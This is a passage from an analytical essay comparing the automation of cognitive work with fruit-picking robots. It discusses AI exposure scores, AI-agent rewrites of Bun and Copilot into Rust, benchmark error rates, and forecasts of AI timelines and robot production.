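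Cognitive jobs can do badly for reasons unrelated to AI. If higher interest rates lead software firms and banks to stop hiring, a researcher who compares jobs with high and low exposure will find that the exposed jobs have suffered, and may blame AI. Rai gives the example of wages in exposed and unexposed jobs, which began to diverge before ChatGPT. Some researchers took this as an early sign of AI's effects, but the pattern almost disappeared once Rai allowed for cognitive ability.

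Language models do cognitive work, so it seems right that a good measure of exposure to them would rise with a job's cognitive content. Gao and Huang make a similar point when they argue that every exposure score reflects what the technology of its time could do. This supports using the scores to describe what language models can do, but it doesn't help a researcher separate AI's effect on employment from everything else that affects office jobs. A better way to do that would be to compare jobs that require similar amounts of thinking but differ in how much their workers use AI.

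### Why a low score for farm work is a poor guide to robots

Rai's figures also show that a language-model score can reveal little about physical jobs. The score by Eloundou and colleagues has a correlation of −0.83 with manual work, which makes it close to an inverse measure of how manual a job is. A picker's job therefore scores low whether robots are two years or fifty years away from doing it.

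In the Chicago Fed data, roofers' helpers, forklift drivers and gas pumping station operators all have a Copilot applicability score of 0.01. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by 42% among the helpers but rose by 28% among the drivers and 49% among the station operators. Copilot can't do any of these jobs, and its score doesn't distinguish the occupation that shrank from the two that grew.

Gao and Huang offer a simple formula that makes the problem easier to see. They sort the steps in each job into four types: language, perception, physical handling, and work that depends on a human being, such as comforting a patient. A job's exposure at a given time is then:

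Exposure = sum over the four types of (share of the job × what AI can do × willingness to let AI do it)

Suppose a picker's job is 10% language, 30% perception and 60% physical handling, and that growers are happy to use any machine that works, so willingness is 1 throughout. If AI's ability is 0.9 in language, 0.5 in perception and 0.1 in handling, the job's exposure is:

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.30

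If better robots raised the handling figure from 0.1 to 0.7, exposure would more than double, to 0.66. A score that covers only language models would include only the first term, so it would stay at 0.09.

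## Which of the farm obstacles apply to cognitive work

Engineers have worked on fruit-picking robots for forty years, while language models learned to write working programs within a few. It is tempting to draw a conclusion about jobs from this contrast:

1. Robots have failed at hand work on farms.
2. AI is succeeding at cognitive work.
3. So machines will take over cognitive jobs before physical ones.

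The farm record supports only the first premise, and only for tasks such as picking, since machines took over wheat and cotton long ago. The second premise needs its own evidence, because another fifty years of failed strawberry robots would not show whether AI can do a bookkeeper's job. Even with that evidence, the conclusion follows only if the obstacles that stopped farm robots don't also stop AI in an office, and some of them do.

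| Obstacle | In fruit picking | In cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Leaves and branches hide fruit | Carries over where knowledge is unwritten |
| Irreversible damage | A bruised apple stays bruised | Carries over where nobody can check or undo the work |
| Speed | One arm is slower than a person | Mostly absent |
| Capital per worker replaced | Roughly $90,000 per seasonal picker | Small for the user, large for AI companies |
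| Seasonal idleness | About 900 hours of work a year | Absent |
| Scarce training data | Few recordings of picking | Absent for code, present for management |
| The last few per cent | A crew has to pick what the robot leaves | Carries over as the cost of checking |
| Redesign of the workplace | New trees take years to bear a full crop | Carries over, but is usually faster |
| Cheap labour | Low wages limit what a robot can save | Weaker, because office wages are higher |

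### Two large programs rewritten by AI

Some of the best evidence for the second premise comes from very long software jobs that AI agents did in 2026. One was a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and is downloaded 22 million times a month. Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, thought that moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust would prevent many of them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. At least two other copies searched each writer's code for bugs without seeing the writer's reasoning. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

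GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, also rewrote the program behind its Copilot agent in Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led most of the work, with support from a team. Toub says it took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the team made the change in 128 batches, with automated tests and human review.

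Sumner works for Anthropic and GitHub sells Copilot, so both had reasons to present the results favourably. Still, both rewrites produced working programs, which is good evidence that AI can do this kind of work. They are much weaker evidence that AI replaces programmers, because people would probably not have done either rewrite without it. Sumner says Bun would never have spent a year on a manual rewrite, and *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) introduces its project as one that "wasn't affordable before agents".

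Rewriting an existing program also suits AI unusually well. The old program shows what the new one should do, and tests reveal most mistakes. Bun already had tests that made more than a million checks and worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. Its developers had written them for their own use, much as growers planted apple trees in flat walls to get more fruit. A company that wants a new program has no old one to compare it with, and may not know what it wants until it has tried a few versions.

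### Hidden information and irreversible damage

Even with so many tests, the Bun rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a result and carried out a necessary step, but Rust removes that type of check from the released version of a program, so the step was lost too. Engineer's Codex warns that hidden behaviour in the old program is "exactly what agents miss".

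An AI agent can usually search for hidden information more easily than a robot can. It can run an old program thousands of times without changing it, whereas a robot arm that pushes a leaf aside may also move the fruit. But an agent can't find what nobody has written down. If only one accountant knows why a client's invoices go out late, the agent has to realise there is something to ask about and then ask.

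Damage is also easier to undo in software than in an orchard, where robot arms can't reattach the apples they knock off a tree. About two minutes into the main translation of Bun, the agents started running commands that interfered with each other's unfinished work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands, and the work resumed.

Mistakes in other cognitive work are harder to undo. A company may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account, and a patient may take the wrong dose before anyone notices. In such jobs, a person has to check the AI's work before it takes effect, so the savings depend heavily on how long checking takes.

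### How much the last few per cent matter

A small error rate can still be a problem when AI has to do many tasks in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, those five would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in all, only 86% of the time.

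If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell completely at random, it would pass only 61% of the groups:

0.97^16 = 0.61

The real figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. This clustering helps employers because they can keep the tasks a model always fails for people, but only once someone has identified them.

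The exam is deliberately harsh, because its writers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try, and nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly.

The type of error is more relevant to farm work. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. The models often misjudged positions or miscounted objects, and 16% of the failures involved partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with symbols. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the share of groups passed by 42 percentage points in mathematics and algorithms, but by only 3 points in vision. In a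 larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and language.

This looks like an example of Moravec's paradox in a chatbot, and it suggests that office work involving drawings, charts or photographs will be harder to automate than work with text alone. But the weakness may not last long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 74% of the vision groups, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 90%.

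Suppose a person takes 60 minutes to write a report, an AI writes one at negligible cost, and 5% of the AI's reports are so bad that the person has to write them again. If checking takes 10 minutes and catches every bad report, the human time per report is:

10 + (0.05 × 60) = 13 minutes

AI would save 78% of the person's time. If checking took 50 minutes because the person had to reread all the sources, AI would save only 12%. Halving the error rate would raise that to 14%, so in this job faster checking would help much more than a better model.

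Supervision had a similar effect in the apple budget by Charlton and colleagues, where a robot lost most of its value if it needed its own operator. An office may also need to keep some staff to handle the cases that AI gets wrong, much as a grower needs a crew to pick the apples that the robot leaves.

### Speed and cost

At their fastest, the copies of Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of Bun a minute, though none of that code worked at first. The speed came largely from the number of copies running at once. Three engineers work roughly 6,000 hours in a year. Sixty-four copies, the most that ran at once, would have worked nearly 17,000 hours if they had all run day and night for 11 days. By this rough count, each copy did less per hour than an engineer, partly because many were checking other copies' code.

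This fits Ege Erdil's argument in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at long research tasks. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder work. Apple-picking robots have the same difficulty, since the last apples on the tree take the most time. Unlike AI, which started out much faster than people, robot arms started out slower.

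Software also costs much less to copy than farm machinery. The $165,000 rewrite of Bun cost less than a cent per download when spread over a month's downloads. The apple robot in Charlton and colleagues' budget picks about as much as three people, so at $300,000 the grower invests roughly $90,000 for each picker it replaces, compared with about $17,000 to employ that picker for the season.

AI still needs a lot of capital, but AI companies pay for it and charge their customers by use. Erdil expects that automating all remote work would at first require at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who now do it. That could mean spending trillions of dollars a year on data centres. But the same chip can be used to write code in the morning and translate contracts in the afternoon, so it needn't sit idle the way an apple-picking robot does outside the harvest season.

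Cheap labour protects some office jobs from automation, though less than it protects farm jobs. By Sumner's estimates, the AI rewrite cost less than three engineers would have if each cost more than $55,000 a year, not counting Sumner's own time. Many companies, especially outside rich countries, pay programmers less than that, but they would still have gained from finishing in 11 days instead of a year.

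### Training data and changing how people work

Programmers have published huge amounts of code, while there are few recordings of robots picking fruit. Other cognitive jobs are less well recorded than programming, and Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, expected the shortage of data to be particularly severe for senior management. Companies keep the minutes of a meeting, but they rarely record everything a manager noticed or which options she rejected. Practice is also difficult in such jobs. A coding agent can rerun a failing test in seconds, but nobody can rerun a merger to see whether a different decision would have worked better.

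The need to redesign the workplace also applies to cognitive work. Growers have to reshape their trees for robots, and firms may have to write down unwritten rules, give AI access to their files and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. This partly explains why people in computing jobs used Claude for much less than it could theoretically do. Offices can change faster than orchards, though. GitHub, for example, replaced its program piece by piece while shipping 135 releases.

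The comparison suggests that many cognitive tasks will be automated before physical farm work, especially those that are digital and easy to check. It doesn't support that conclusion for every office job. Negotiation has more in common with strawberry picking than with moving Bun to Rust when mistakes are expensive and the negotiator's knowledge is mostly unwritten.

### Erdil's case that dexterity comes later

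Even if cognitive work is automated first, physical work could follow two or fifty years later. In a 2024 essay, Erdil starts from Moravec's evolutionary explanation but rejects the idea that computers just lack processing power. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations per second, which is 10 to 1,000 times Moravec's estimate but about what one data-centre chip can do. So if people handle objects better than computers do, their brains must be using better methods.

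The human genome is too small to encode those skills directly. It holds about 400 megabytes of information, while Erdil estimates that the connections in a brain hold 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much. Erdil argues that evolution instead shaped how the brain learns, with the longest and strongest selection on perception and movement. Machines can make up for worse learning methods with far more data, as they did with language. Erdil therefore expected research, software and parts of management to be automated before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

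The first part of that forecast looks right two years later. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move. Agents now rewrite large programs. Erdil also separated jobs that need dexterity from jobs that people merely do in person, such as teaching. Many exposure scores blur this distinction.

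The farm record supports Erdil's argument where a robot has to pick as a person does, by finding each fruit and reaching through the leaves. The argument is less useful for predicting when the job will disappear, because the tomato harvester replaced thousands of pickers without matching any of the skills that evolution had given them. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* also challenges the idea that we can predict AI's next abilities from what people find hard. Researchers choose which problems to work on, so the examples that made the paradox famous are not a fair sample of all tasks.

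In 2025, Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten. One reason was that AI research needs experiments and real-world data as well as ideas, which would limit how much AI could speed up its own development. If Erdil is right, the gap between when cognitive and physical work are automated may be fairly small, because robots will also improve during those 20 years.

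Erdil has since become less cautious. His median forecast for full automation is now 2040, and he sees about a 20% chance that AI improves so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Daniel Kokotajlo, the other researcher in that debate, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be progress, but folding laundry is an easier test than picking fruit, because clothes don't bruise and a robot can practise on the same ones all year.

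### Could advanced AI build the robots quickly?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that physical work could be automated soon after cognitive work. Once AI can do all cognitive work, they expect it to direct human workers so well that physical output rises tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers and build more robots, doubling in number about once a year at first and faster later.

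Robots could also be very profitable. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, or 1,000 hours of work. In an orchard with a 900-hour season, the same robot would take slightly more than one harvest to pay for itself, which is still an excellent investment. If it picked only as fast as one arm of the robot in the Washington trials, it would take almost three harvests, before counting any damaged fruit.

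A short season alone would mean that cheap, capable robots reached orchards later than warehouses and factories, but it would not keep them out. A robot that could do several jobs might pick apples in autumn and pack boxes for the rest of the year, which would remove much of the disadvantage.

The first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's argument applies poorly to picking. AI instructions might help an untrained worker assemble a machine, but a strawberry picker can already see the berry, and no instruction will make her hands much faster. The second stage depends on robots that can do the work. The burst of patenting after the Bracero programme ended didn't produce a machine that could replace strawberry pickers, which is some evidence that inventive effort alone may not be enough. But that effort was tiny compared with what Davidson and Hadshar have in mind, and came long before robots could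 learn from data.

### The minimum delay

A common reply is that the time needed to build factories, run field tests and grow trees sets a minimum delay, however capable the AI is. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, whose current supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

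If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. Davidson and Hadshar would therefore expect faster growth.

Manufacturing enough robots is probably a smaller obstacle for fruit picking than for physical work as a whole. Picking robots don't need legs or human hands, and the world already makes about 570,000 robotic arms a year. With eight arms per machine and 54 acres per machine each season, as in Gallardo's budget, one year's output could cover 3.8 million acres, many times the area of all American apple orchards. Most of these arms are designed for factories, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of arms isn't keeping robots out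 of orchards.

Field testing sets a firmer limit. If AI finished designing a good apple robot at the start of 2028, growers in Washington could test it that autumn, and growers in New Zealand could test an improved version a few months later. If a manufacturer took the risk of building a factory in the meantime, the robot could be on sale for Washington's 2029 harvest. Testing a thousand machines at once would provide more data from each harvest, but it wouldn't show how a machine holds up in its third season.

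The minimum delay is therefore closer to two years than twenty in orchards that already have suitable trees. Growers without them would have to replant and wait several more years. General use would take longer still, judging by the tomato harvester, which took about five years to spread, and the cotton picker, which took about sixteen.

Small farms would probably be the last to get robots. A $30,000 robot costs as much as all the labour for a season of rice on more than 100 hectares in Bangladesh. Farmers there would have to rent one, as they now rent power tillers, and its owner could probably earn more by renting it to a factory.
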